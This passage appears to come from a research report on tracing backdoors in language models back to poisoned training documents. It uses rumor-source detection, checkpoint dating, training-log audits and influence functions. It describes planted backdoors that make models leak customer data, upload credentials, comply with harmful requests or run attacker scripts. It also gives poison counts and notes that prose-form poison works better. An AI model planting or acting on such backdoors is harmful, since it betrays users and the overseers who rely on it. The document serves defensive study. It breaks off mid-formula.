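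Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli developed this idea in 2012. Their observers record when the information arrived and which neighbour passed it on, as Ru, Moore and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inferring Patient Zero on Temporal Networks via Graph Neural Networks*. The method then chooses the source that makes those records most probable, allowing for uncertainty in the routes and delays.

In *Rumour Source Detection in Social Networks using Partial Observations*, Alexandru and Dragotti combine observers with repeated rumors, assuming that one source starts ten rumors at known times. Each observer records what fraction of the ten has arrived by each moment, and the method uses this to estimate the observer's distance from the source. It keeps the nodes that roughly match all the estimated distances, then picks the one whose predicted arrivals best fit the recorded ones. In simulations on an artificial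 network of 1,000 nodes, it always found the source when at least 5% of the nodes were observers. On a 192-node part of Facebook, it found the source 94% of the time when at least 15% were observers. The tests do not separate the benefit of arrival times from the benefit of having ten rumors.

Even a simple use of timing guarantees a minimum success rate. In *Hiding the Rumor Source* (2015), each node other than the source is a spy with probability p, and the investigator accuses whoever passed the message to the first spy that received it. The first node to hear from the source is a spy with probability p, so the accusation is correct with probability at least p, however the message spreads. For ordinary spreading on a regular tree, the probability of finding the source with spies approaches 1 as the number of neighbours per node grows. With only a single snapshot of which nodes have the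 message, it never exceeds about 31% once the rumor has spread widely.

### Several sources

All these results assume a single source. If two sources start the same rumor, an estimator that expects one may choose a place between them. Suppose two sources are 20 steps apart on a line and the rumor spreads ten steps in each direction from both. The rumor then covers one continuous stretch, and the middle of that stretch is ten steps from either source.

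Searching for a set of sources takes much more work than searching for a single one. A snapshot with 1,000 infected nodes has 1,000 possible single sources, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The number of sources is also hard to estimate from a snapshot. If the investigator allows any number and does not know how long the rumor has been spreading, the best-fitting explanation is that every infected node was a source and the rumor has not spread. A useful method must therefore fix the number beforehand or penalise extra sources.

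*Identifying Rumor Sources Using Dominant Eigenvalue of Nonbacktracking Matrix* (2018) presents a method that selects the set of sources that minimizes the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix, instead of calculating a full likelihood for each set. The matrix represents the routes a rumor can follow without immediately turning back, and it changes with the choice of sources. In experiments on artificial and real networks, the method was generally more accurate than the existing methods it was compared with.

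### Tests on larger networks

*Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks*, a survey by Sattarov and Choi (2025), notes that most analyses of complex networks such as Facebook still approximate them as trees. Simulations are therefore the main evidence on how well source detection works in networks with many loops.

Ru and colleagues simulated disease outbreaks on five real contact networks, including meetings in a hospital ward, sexual contacts and emails. For each network, they trained a neural network on 19,600 simulated outbreaks and tested it on 200 more. With the lower of two infection rates, it found the source every time among the 75 people in the hospital. On the other four networks, which had between 625 and 5,762 nodes, it identified the source in 28% to 50% of outbreaks and ranked it in the top five candidates in 59% to 92%. The Jordan center was the true source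 in only 2% to 7% of outbreaks on those four.

The neural network was trained on outbreaks that followed the same rules and range of infection rates as the test outbreaks, an advantage an investigator might not have. It still worked fairly well when infection records were missing. On the network of sexual contacts, the source was among the top five candidates about 70% of the time even when 80% of people's states were unknown. Missing contacts hurt its performance more, because they hide the routes the disease could have taken.

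*Finding Patient Zero via Low-Dimensional Geometric Embeddings* (Huber and Kaaser, 2026) tested a simpler estimator on random networks, mostly with 10,000 nodes. The estimator lists each node's distances to all the infected nodes, compresses the lists, and chooses the node whose compressed list is closest to the average for the infected nodes. It worked best when the network had just enough edges to connect a large part of it. With fewer edges the disease hardly spread, and with many more it reached nodes everywhere so quickly that the pattern of infections was little help in finding the source.

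Huber and Kaaser report the true source's rank as a fraction of the whole network. In a network of 10,000 nodes, a rank in the top 1% can still leave up to 100 candidates, which matters if each accusation leads to a costly investigation.

### Hiding the source

Source detection works partly because ordinary rumors spread outwards in all directions, which keeps the source near the middle. Someone who controls how the message spreads can prevent this. In *Spy vs. Spy*, Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues (2014) designed a spreading rule that does this, called adaptive diffusion, to protect people who post anonymous messages under authoritarian governments.

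The source first passes the message and a token to a random neighbour. Whoever holds the token is the "virtual source", and the message spreads evenly around that node. After every two time steps, the holder either keeps the token or passes it to a neighbour farther from the true source. If the token moves, the message spreads only on the side farther from the true source until the new holder is at the centre. The nodes that have the message again form a balanced tree, but the true source is no longer in the middle.

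On a tree of degree 3, the message has reached ten nodes after four steps. One holds the token, three are next to it, and six are two steps away. If the first holder keeps the token, which happens with probability 1/3, the source is one of the three nearer nodes. Otherwise it is one of the six farther ones. Each of these nine nodes is therefore the source with probability 1/9, since 1/3 divided by three and 2/3 divided by six are both 1/9.

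If a rumor spread to ten nodes in the ordinary way, its source could be identified about 32% of the time. As the message spreads further, the holder adjusts the probability of keeping the token so that every infected node except the holder remains equally likely to be the source. After 20 steps, 3,070 nodes are infected and the best guess has a 1 in 3,069 chance of being right. An investigator who chose the center would always be wrong, because the node there is the holder. Hiding the source this way makes the message take at most about twice as long to reach a given number of nodes as the fastest possible spread.

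The protection is weaker on irregular trees. When half the nodes have degree 3 and half have degree 5, the infected set grows about 2.8-fold with each further layer of nodes, but the probability of detecting the source only halves. The best guess is then far more accurate than picking an infected node at random. Fanti and colleagues also ran simulations on a network of 9,502 Facebook users. The source remained hard to identify when the investigator knew which pairs of users had passed the message between them, but not in which direction.

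Extra evidence can defeat this kind of hiding too. *Rumor source detection with multiple observations under adaptive diffusions* (Rácz and Richey, 2020) studies several independent messages from the same source on an infinite regular tree. A weak form of hiding is still possible with two snapshots, but with three, a simple algorithm finds the source with a probability that does not shrink as the messages spread, whichever version of adaptive diffusion the source uses. If some nodes are spies that record arrival times, no spreading rule can reduce their chance of finding the source below the share of nodes that are spies.

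## Where training a model resembles a spreading rumor and where it does not

Source detection and traceback both work backwards from an outcome to its cause, so both can take the form of a statistical inference.

### Two inference problems

For a rumor, the possible cause is a node v, and the evidence is the snapshot G. By Bayes' rule,

P(v | G) ∝ P(G | v) × P(v),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood P(G | v) is the chance that a rumor starting at v would produce G. The prior P(v) is how plausible v was as a source before anyone saw G.

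For traceback, the possible cause is a set S of documents from the corpus, and the evidence E is the trained model and its behaviour on the logged input:

P(S | E) ∝ P(E | S) × P(S).

This likelihood is harder to define because the owner already knows that the model trained on every document in the corpus and is trying to find which ones contributed to the backdoor. One workable definition of P(E | S) is the chance that the same backdoor would appear if the developer trained on S and replaced every other document with harmless text.

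Under that definition, the whole corpus explains the backdoor very well, because training on all of it produced the backdoor. As in the search for several rumor sources, the investigator must therefore favour small sets, in this case by giving them higher prior probability.

Tracing poisoned files also involves far more candidates than tracing a rumor. A rumor with one source and 80,020 infected nodes has 80,020 possible sources, and on a tree Shah and Zaman's method scores them all in one pass. If 20 of 80,020 files are poisoned, as in Gao and colleagues' tests, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁹ possible sets of 20, and calculating the likelihood of one set would take at least one training run.

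### The comparison term by term

| Term | Spreading rumor | Training a model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | A person or account that can catch the rumor and pass it on | A document, which can only be a source | Poor |
| Edge | A contact that can carry the rumor | Nothing between documents; each one changes the model's weights | None |
| Infection time | When each node hears the rumor | When the model first shows the backdoor | One time instead of many |
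| Snapshot | The infected nodes at one moment | A saved copy of the model and its behaviour | Partial |
| Source | Usually one node | Usually many documents acting together | Partial |
| Prior | Which nodes could have started the rumor | Which documents an attacker could have planted | Good |

The comparison fails mainly because documents do not infect one another. At each training step, the developer takes a batch of documents and adjusts the weights W. In its simplest form, the rule is

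new W = old W − η × (gradient of the loss on the batch),

where the loss measures the model's prediction errors and η sets the size of the adjustment. Every document acts on the same weights, and a clean document stays clean however many poisoned ones surround it. Only the model acquires the backdoor. Drawn as a network, this would be a star with the model at the centre and the documents around it. All the documents are one step from the model, so the shape gives no reason to suspect one more than another.

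The formulas for rumors spreading on trees do not apply to training. Rumor centrality counts the orders in which a rumor could have reached the infected nodes, but in training the developer chose the order of the documents and may have a record of it. The limit of 0.307 on the detection probability comes from the random sizes of the branches around a source. A corpus has no such branches, so traceback may succeed more or less often than that.

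Poisoned documents also act together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with a backdoor that produces gibberish. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, so no single document among the 250 is the source as one person can be the source of a rumor. Different sets of causes may also fit the same evidence. *Source Localization of Graph Diffusion via Variational Autoencoders for Graph Inverse Problems* (2022) gives a network example in which two sets of sources with no node in common produce the same snapshot.

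In other ways, a model's owner is better off than an epidemiologist. The owner can read the suspected documents and retrain the model without some of them, but an epidemiologist cannot rerun an epidemic without patient zero.

No published work seems to apply source detection directly to the documents in a training corpus. Zhan and colleagues' November 2026 review covers applications including epidemics, online rumors, cyberattacks, brain activity and supply chains, but not training data. The closest work is on federated learning, in which many clients train a model on their own data and a central server combines their updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) starts from a misclassified input and looks for the clients that poisoned the model, but the clients all send their updates to one server, so there is no chain of transmission to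 reconstruct. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) addresses a different problem despite its similar name, since it tries to work out which client held a given training record.

In gossip learning, participants coordinate training among themselves over a real network, without a central server. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) measures the effects of poisoning in such a network but does not address how to find where it began. Copied documents, models and agents also form real networks, and source detection suits these networks better than it suits a corpus.

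### What carries over

Some parts of source detection do not depend on a network. An investigator can still rank candidate documents by how well they explain the evidence, even with a rough substitute for the likelihood. Zhan and colleagues warn that such scores are not necessarily probabilities. An investigator cannot read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a document is poisoned without checking the scores against known cases.

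An investigator can also report a set of suspects with a stated coverage, meaning the chance that the set contains the true source. With many poisoned documents, "90% coverage" could mean a 90% chance that the set contains all of them, or that it contains 90% of them on average, so the investigator has to say which. One way to check the figure is to plant backdoors in test models and measure the coverage there, although a real attacker may write a different kind of poison.

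A prior over suspects is useful here too. If a document from one supplier is ten times as likely to be poisoned as a document from elsewhere, the evidence against it can be ten times weaker and still leave it equally suspect. The prior can reflect who could edit a page, when a file arrived and whether anyone reviewed it.

Combining observations helps only if they are independent enough. Twenty harmful responses from one model all come from the same training run, much as two snapshots of one rumor reflect the same chance events early in its spread. Two models trained separately on overlapping corpora provide better evidence. If both have the backdoor, the poisoned documents are most likely among those that appear in both corpora, unless the attacker poisoned each corpus separately.

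Information theory also sets a minimum on the evidence needed to find the poisoned files. If all sets of 20 files among 80,020 are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 265 bits of information. Fano's inequality, which Zhan and colleagues apply to source detection, implies that an investigator needs at least 131 bits to be right half the time. Retraining without some files and checking whether the backdoor is gone gives a yes or no, which is at most one bit, so an investigator with no other evidence would need at least 131 such tests. Clues in the files' text or origin can greatly reduce that number.

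### Dating the backdoor with checkpoints

A series of checkpoints, with a record of the order in which the model saw its data, is the closest counterpart in training to observers who note when a rumor reaches them. The owner gives the logged prompt to each checkpoint, finds the first one with the backdoor, and looks up which documents the model had seen by then. Documents seen after that checkpoint may have strengthened the backdoor but cannot have created it.

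Timing is less useful for tracing a backdoor than for tracing a rumor. An investigator can compare when a rumor reached different places, but a training run has only one model to observe, and so only one date for when the backdoored behaviour appeared.

How much that date helps depends on where the poisoned documents are in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on 143,000 batches of 1,024 documents and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 batches. These are the batch numbers for Pythia, an open model that Souly and colleagues used in some experiments. An attacker has planted 250 documents, and the backdoor appears once the model has seen 200 of them. The 200 is invented, but it lies between the 100 documents that failed to create a backdoor and the 250 that succeeded.

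| | All poison between batches 71,000 and 72,000 | Poison spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with the backdoor | 72,000 | 115,000 |
| Share of the corpus seen by then | 50% | 80% |
| Poisoned documents seen by then | 250 | About 201 |
| Poisoned documents in the last 1,000 batches before that checkpoint | 250 | 1 or 2 |

If the poison is bunched, the owner can search only the last 1,000 batches, which cuts the search from 146 million documents to about one million without losing any poison. The share of poisoned documents rises from 1 in 586,000 to 1 in 4,100. That is still far too low to flag every remaining document as poisoned, but a slower method now has far fewer documents to examine.

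If the poison is spread evenly, most of this gain disappears. The owner can exclude the last fifth of the corpus, but the remainder still has one poisoned document in every 586,000. The cut also excludes about 49 poisoned documents, so recall cannot exceed about 80%. Concentrating on the last 1,000 batches would be worse, because they contain only the one or two poisoned documents that happened to push the model into the backdoored behaviour.

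Poisoned documents from web data are more likely to be spread evenly through training than bunched together. Hu and colleagues assume that they enter the pretraining corpus at random positions, and Souly and colleagues consider random positions more plausible than bunching in fine-tuning too. Bunching could happen if a developer trains on one supplier's data all at once, or if an insider tampers with part of the run.

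The owner cannot tell from the date alone which case applies. They could test this by training a much earlier checkpoint on the suspicious 1,000 batches. If the backdoor appears again, those batches are enough to cause it. An experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that this would work for very concentrated poison. They resumed Pythia's training after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, using batches of entirely poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor was strong after about four batches from all three starting points. They used the same small learning rate each time, and the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier at the rate Pythia originally used.

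Even when the poisoned examples are concentrated in one part of training, finding that part may not reveal which examples were poisoned. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) fine-tuned a small model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers like those that were rewarded. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some answers earned a bonus for containing a nonsense word. Several attribution methods picked out the bonus answers four to five times as often as chance, but so did ranking steps by the size of their gradients, which ignored the nonsense word. When the comparison was limited to early steps that had changed the model, no method picked out the bonus answers meaningfully better than chance.

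Part of this was unavoidable, because all the answers in a step shared one recorded gradient. When Nautiyal scored answers individually, the results changed from one training run to another. This test had to use newly generated answers because the logs contained only hashes, short codes that can confirm a known text but cannot be turned back into it. The owner of such a log can still use it to date a document they have kept.

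### When the date misleads

A backdoor may appear well after the model has seen most of the poison. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) tracks visually triggered backdoors as they pass from a teacher model to a student model. The attack success rate stays near zero for a long time, then jumps at a point that varies with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The owner therefore cannot reliably use the date a backdoor appeared to work out how much poison the model had seen.

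The training loss may not help find the date either. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs. When the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum, the seed decided whether a backdoor formed, and the loss showed no sign of it beforehand. The owner has to test the trigger on each checkpoint. Measuring the probability that the checkpoint gives to the logged harmful response is more sensitive than counting successes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that this kind of word-by-word record can show when a model learns a specific prediction.

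Some backdoors do not show at the checkpoints where the model learned them. Hu and colleagues put poison only in the pretraining data, but the attack success rate stayed low until the model learned the format of conversations from clean fine-tuning data. For their largest model and most effective attack, it then rose to 92%, counted over 32 attempts per prompt. An owner who looked only at the interval in which the backdoor appeared would wrongly blame the clean data. Souly and colleagues point out a similar problem with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse them. The owner could give every pretraining checkpoint the same clean fine-tuning before testing it, which requires one extra training run per checkpoint.

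A checkpoint without a backdoor may still have been trained on poisoned documents, because backdoors can fade. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The order of the data can also matter. In one set of their fine-tuning tests, 20 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor at the beginning of training but not at the end. If the first checkpoint already has the backdoor, the cause predates the log and may lie in a base model that another company trained.

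### Checking the log with Proof-of-Training-Steps

Working out when a backdoor entered a model depends on an accurate training log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) offers a statistical check of such a log. A checkpoint tends to memorise its most recent training data better than the rest of the corpus, so an auditor can test whether the declared order of the data fits that pattern.

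*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct check called Proof-of-Training-Steps, meant to catch an insider who declares one batch of data and secretly trains on another. The trainer and an auditor start from the same checkpoint. The trainer runs one step and reports the new weights, the batch and the settings. The auditor repeats the step on the declared batch, updating only the model's last layers to save time, and measures the distance between the two sets of weights in those layers. An honest trainer's weights should match almost exactly. The auditor rejects the step if the distance exceeds a threshold set from the normal variation between repeated honest runs.

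Seddik and colleagues tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning 10% to 75% of a batch. The backdoors made the models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. When the auditor checked only the output layer, 10% poison produced a clear difference in three of the models, but Llama 3.2 1B needed 50%. This is a serious gap because a single step with 10% poison already made Llama refuse 56% of triggered requests on average, the highest rate of the four. Checking up to five more layers improved detection, especially for Llama. The auditor's step was sometimes three times as fast as the trainer's.

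In a test on the smallest model, the trainer hid up to three extra poisoned steps before reporting, which made the difference easier to detect. But when the auditor verified several steps together on Llama, detection got worse because errors built up in the layers the auditor had not updated. Seddik and colleagues report distances between weights, but not how often the check would catch an attack or wrongly flag an honest trainer. They have tested the method only on fine-tuning small models, and it requires the trainer and auditor to use identical hardware.

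A failed check can trace tampering to a single training step, but the documents the trainer secretly used may not be in the owner's corpus. If the poison is already in the declared batch, as it would be if an attacker had planted it on the web, the auditor trains on the same poison and the weights match, so the check passes.

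## How few documents plant a backdoor, and how precise a search must be

If the owner finds no tampering in the training log, they have to search the corpus for the poisoned documents. The difficulty depends mainly on how many there are and how large the corpus is. Researchers studying pretraining had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption.

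### Count and share

The experiments used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models of every size received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Training every combination with three random seeds produced 72 models.

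Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested, while 100 were too few. The backdoor made models produce gibberish after a trigger, which the researchers measured by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. A rise of 50 means noticeably broken text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

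They found the same pattern with two other behaviours. When they varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5% for a backdoor that switches Pythia from English to German, success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

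In pretraining, the arrangement of the poisoned documents had a small effect on how many the model needed. The number stayed the same whether Souly and colleagues put poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth. It rose somewhat when they poisoned half of a batch instead of a tenth. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poison, and packing the documents into fewer batches leaves fewer such steps. Poison from the web would usually be too thinly spread for this to matter.

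The position of the poisoned examples in the training data mattered more in fine-tuning. Spreading them through the data worked best. When they came at the start, the backdoor mostly faded as the model trained on the clean examples that followed. Placing them at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but not when the learning rate shrank towards zero over the run.

### What later clean training does

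The German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly over at least 1,700 batches of clean text. How fast it faded depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison, but they found no clear pattern. In one of these tests, some phrases that looked similar to the trigger also switched the model to German just after the poisoning, but they soon stopped working as clean training continued. An investigator who tries near variants of a trigger may therefore miss a backdoor that still works.

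Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. Their experiments therefore left open whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive realistic post-training.

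Hu and colleagues tested this with the backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's script. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages: imitating good answers, learning which of two answers is safer, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

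The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string, a run of unusual punctuation that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary string, any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user could type without the attacker's help. The poisoned documents were either example dialogues in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command, or ordinary prose that states the rule linking trigger to command as a fact, for instance in a note about a software change.

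The table gives the attack success rate after all post-training, with 32 attempts per prompt. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Trigger and form of poison | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, prose | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string, dialogues | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, prose | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, dialogues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

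On a single attempt, the two prose backdoors in the 4B model succeeded 50.9% and 1.8% of the time. Results also varied widely between runs. For the 1.7B model with the ordinary string and prose, the three runs ranged from 24% to 84%.

Poisoned prose worked better than poisoned dialogues at every size. A searcher who expects the poison to resemble the incident would look for a request followed by a harmful command, which would find the dialogues but could miss the prose, because it reads like technical documentation. The path in the log also does not have to appear in any poisoned document. After the first stage of post-training, the 4B model produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poison.

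Both forms of poison contain the attacker's command, so an owner who has logged the model's output could search the corpus for the address in that command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could get the model to compose its own commands to suit each situation, which would make such a text search much less useful.

### Where the two studies differ

The 250-document figure does not hold for this backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, with at least one trigger at each model size, and the trained agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4B model from a single training run responded to the rare string on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), with 32 attempts per prompt. With 50,000 documents the rate fell to 0.8%, so the difference is probably noise. The main experiments used roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the corpus.

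Part of the reason may be that the task is harder. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues measured it straight after pretraining. An agent has to retain a rule through three stages of clean training and then apply it in a format that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

Hu and colleagues' main results don't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus, because all three models saw the same amount of poison in the same size of corpus. Their smaller runs varied both, but with only one seed each. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.6% in the 0.6B model (where poison made up 0.07% of the corpus), 20.8% in the 1.7B model (0.025%) and 0.8% in the 4B model (0.01%). Neither number nor share explains this pattern. There is strong evidence that simple behaviours take a constant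 number of poisoned documents, but whether this one does is an open question.

Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents works in larger models, even though those models train on more clean text. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed and found that attack success rises with model size. Both results would follow if larger models learn rare associations more readily and this makes up for the extra clean text.

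Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of scale when they planted a disposition instead of a backdoor. Their poison made models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over a rival, without a trigger. Poison at 0.1% of tokens shifted the preference by about 20 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Text without speaker labels, the format closest to Hu and colleagues' prose, left no measurable effect in the largest model. An owner therefore cannot assume that a larger model retains every kind of poison, or that prose is always the most durable form.

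The number of poisoned documents needed also affects how plausible an attack is. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment an attacker tries to post on a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of entering a training corpus. About 3.4% of pages have comments, text extraction keeps 72% of them, and 5.5% of the resulting pages survive filtering. At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts, and 500,000 would take nearly 400 million.

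### Thresholds in fine-tuning

Planting a backdoor during fine-tuning usually takes fewer poisoned examples, and a small increase in their number can turn failure into success. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, fine-tuned a customer-service agent on 4,000 clean examples plus some meant to teach it to leak a customer's data after a trigger. With 40 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time.

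Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, although the poisoned answers contain only the word "Sure". The threshold hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* describes an agent that uploads a user's credentials once the system date reaches a certain year. It reports no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

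| Planted behaviour | Stage of poisoning | Poisoned documents or examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | Between 100 and 250 |
| Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Leaking a customer's data | Fine-tuning | Between 80 and 100 |
| Uploading credentials | Fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 |
| Running a script, ordinary trigger, 4B model | Pretraining | More than 250; about 500,000 worked |

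The proportion of poisoned examples in the training data still affects whether a backdoor stays hidden. In the *SilentCall* experiments, 31 of 36 working backdoors almost never activated without the trigger when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. If an agent also sometimes misbehaves on ordinary requests, its owner might first look for a small fine-tuning dataset made up mostly of poisoned examples.

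Backdoors in agents also survived further training. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a heavily poisoned customer-service agent on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. They trained another poisoned agent with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing its tasks. It got better at the tasks, but its backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Souly and colleagues repaired their models quickly, but they used data that directly contradicted the planted behaviour. The reinforcement learning gave full reward to an agent that completed its task and also leaked data, so it did not discourage the leak.

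### Unequal sets of poison

Even for a single behaviour, the number of poisoned examples only roughly predicts whether a backdoor will work. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three backdoors. For each one, they kept the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples they poisoned. Attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Most studies choose which examples to poison at random, so an attacker who chooses carefully may need fewer than the published thresholds.

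The effect also depends on which examples are combined. In a small test with a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, Muhamed and colleagues built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most. Two examples had no effect, three gave 33% success and four gave 76%. The four examples that did best on their own gave only 49% together, and four copies of the single best one gave 0%.

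This makes it difficult to determine how much each document contributed to the backdoor. The fourth example added 43 percentage points, but only because the other three were already there. A method that scores documents one at a time could rate the fourth example as unimportant.

Muhamed and colleagues also found that the amount of clean data did matter when every training step used the whole dataset. Doubling the clean data then reduced the success rate of their chosen sets to zero. With ordinary small batches, the same data still produced success rates of up to 71% in some runs. A likely reason is that a step over the whole dataset weights the poison by its share of the data, whereas some small batches contain a much higher concentration of it. The constant count may therefore depend partly on how developers normally train models.

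### Searching a billion documents

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a corpus of one billion, and a search for them has a recall of 96.8% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Shan and colleagues reported that recall for their tool on image and malware classifiers. The search would flag 242 of the poisoned documents and about one million clean ones. Its precision would be 242/1,000,242, or 0.024%, so only about one in 4,100 flagged documents would be poisoned.

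Before the search, the odds that any given document is poisoned are 1 to 4 million. If the search flags a document, those odds rise by a factor of 968, which is the recall divided by the false positive rate (0.968/0.001). The odds are then about 1 to 4,100, so a flagged document is still almost certainly clean.

For a precision of 50%, the search can accuse no more than 242 innocent documents:

false positive rate = 242 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000024.

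That is about 2.4 in ten million, more than 4,000 times lower than 0.1%. A precision of 90% would require a rate of about 2.7 in a hundred million. Better recall hardly helps, since even perfect recall would add only eight poisoned documents to the list.

The same search is much more precise on a small dataset or against an attack that needs more poisoned documents. Recall stays at 96.8% throughout the table.

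| Poisoned documents | Clean documents | Innocents accused at a 0.1% rate | Precision at that rate | Rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 4 | 96% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 80,000 | 80 | 19% | 0.024% |
| 500,000 | 1 billion | 1 million | 33% | 0.048% |
| 250 | 1 billion | 1 million | 0.024% | 0.000024% |

Existing filters are far from the rates in the last column. Boisvert and colleagues tried four ready-made safety models on their poisoned fine-tuning data. On the web-browsing examples, AprielGuard caught 3.2% of the poisoned data and flagged 0.6% of the clean data. On the customer-service examples, GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 7.8% of the poisoned data and flagged 51.8% of the clean data, largely because ordinary customer records contain addresses and card numbers. These filters ran without any information about the backdoored behaviour, which an investigator would have.

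If checkpoints first narrow the search to one million documents that include all 250 poisoned ones, a 0.1% false-positive rate produces 1,000 false positives and a precision of about 19%. Requiring two independent tests to agree would have a similar effect on the full billion documents, flagging about 1,000 clean documents and 234 poisoned ones. But real tests are rarely independent. For example, both could flag a genuine installation guide because it includes instructions to download and run a script.

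Very low false positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a method's rate is below 2.4 in ten million, researchers would have to run it on about 12 million clean documents without flagging any. Flagging none of 80,000 clean files, the number in most of Gao and colleagues' tests, shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 27,000.

The recall an owner needs depends on how many more poisoned documents the attacker planted than the backdoor requires. If 250 documents produced the gibberish backdoor and 100 are too few, removing 150 of them and retraining should stop it. If the attacker planted 10,000, a search with 96.8% recall would miss 320, which is enough to produce the backdoor again.

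## Scoring documents by how training on them changes the model

The safety filters that Boisvert and colleagues tried checked only each document's contents. After an incident, the owner can ask more specifically how the model's response to the logged input would differ if the developer had left each document out of training.

Retraining the model without a document would show how much that document contributed to the backdoored behaviour, but doing this for every document in a corpus of 80,020 would take 80,020 training runs. Training data attribution methods instead estimate each document's contribution and give it a score.

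### The influence function

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each document a weight in training, where 1 leaves the document as it was and 0 removes it. A document's influence is the rate at which the behaviour changes as the document's weight moves slightly away from 1. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to 0, subtracting the influence from the current behaviour would give the behaviour without the document.

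An influence function estimates this rate from the finished model, using gradients and the Hessian. The gradient of a document's loss shows how fast that loss would rise if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. Training on the document moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. The Hessian describes the curvature of the total loss, which is how its gradient changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, even a small change to a parameter makes the model worse on other documents, so a single document cannot move it far.

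If training ends at a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero. Giving document z a little extra weight ε adds ε times its gradient to the sum, and the parameters θ shift until the sum is zero again:

H × (change in θ) + ε × ∇ℓ(z) = 0, so change in θ = −ε × H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Here H is the Hessian and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the document's loss. If B is a number that measures the behaviour, then

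influence of z on B = −∇B · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

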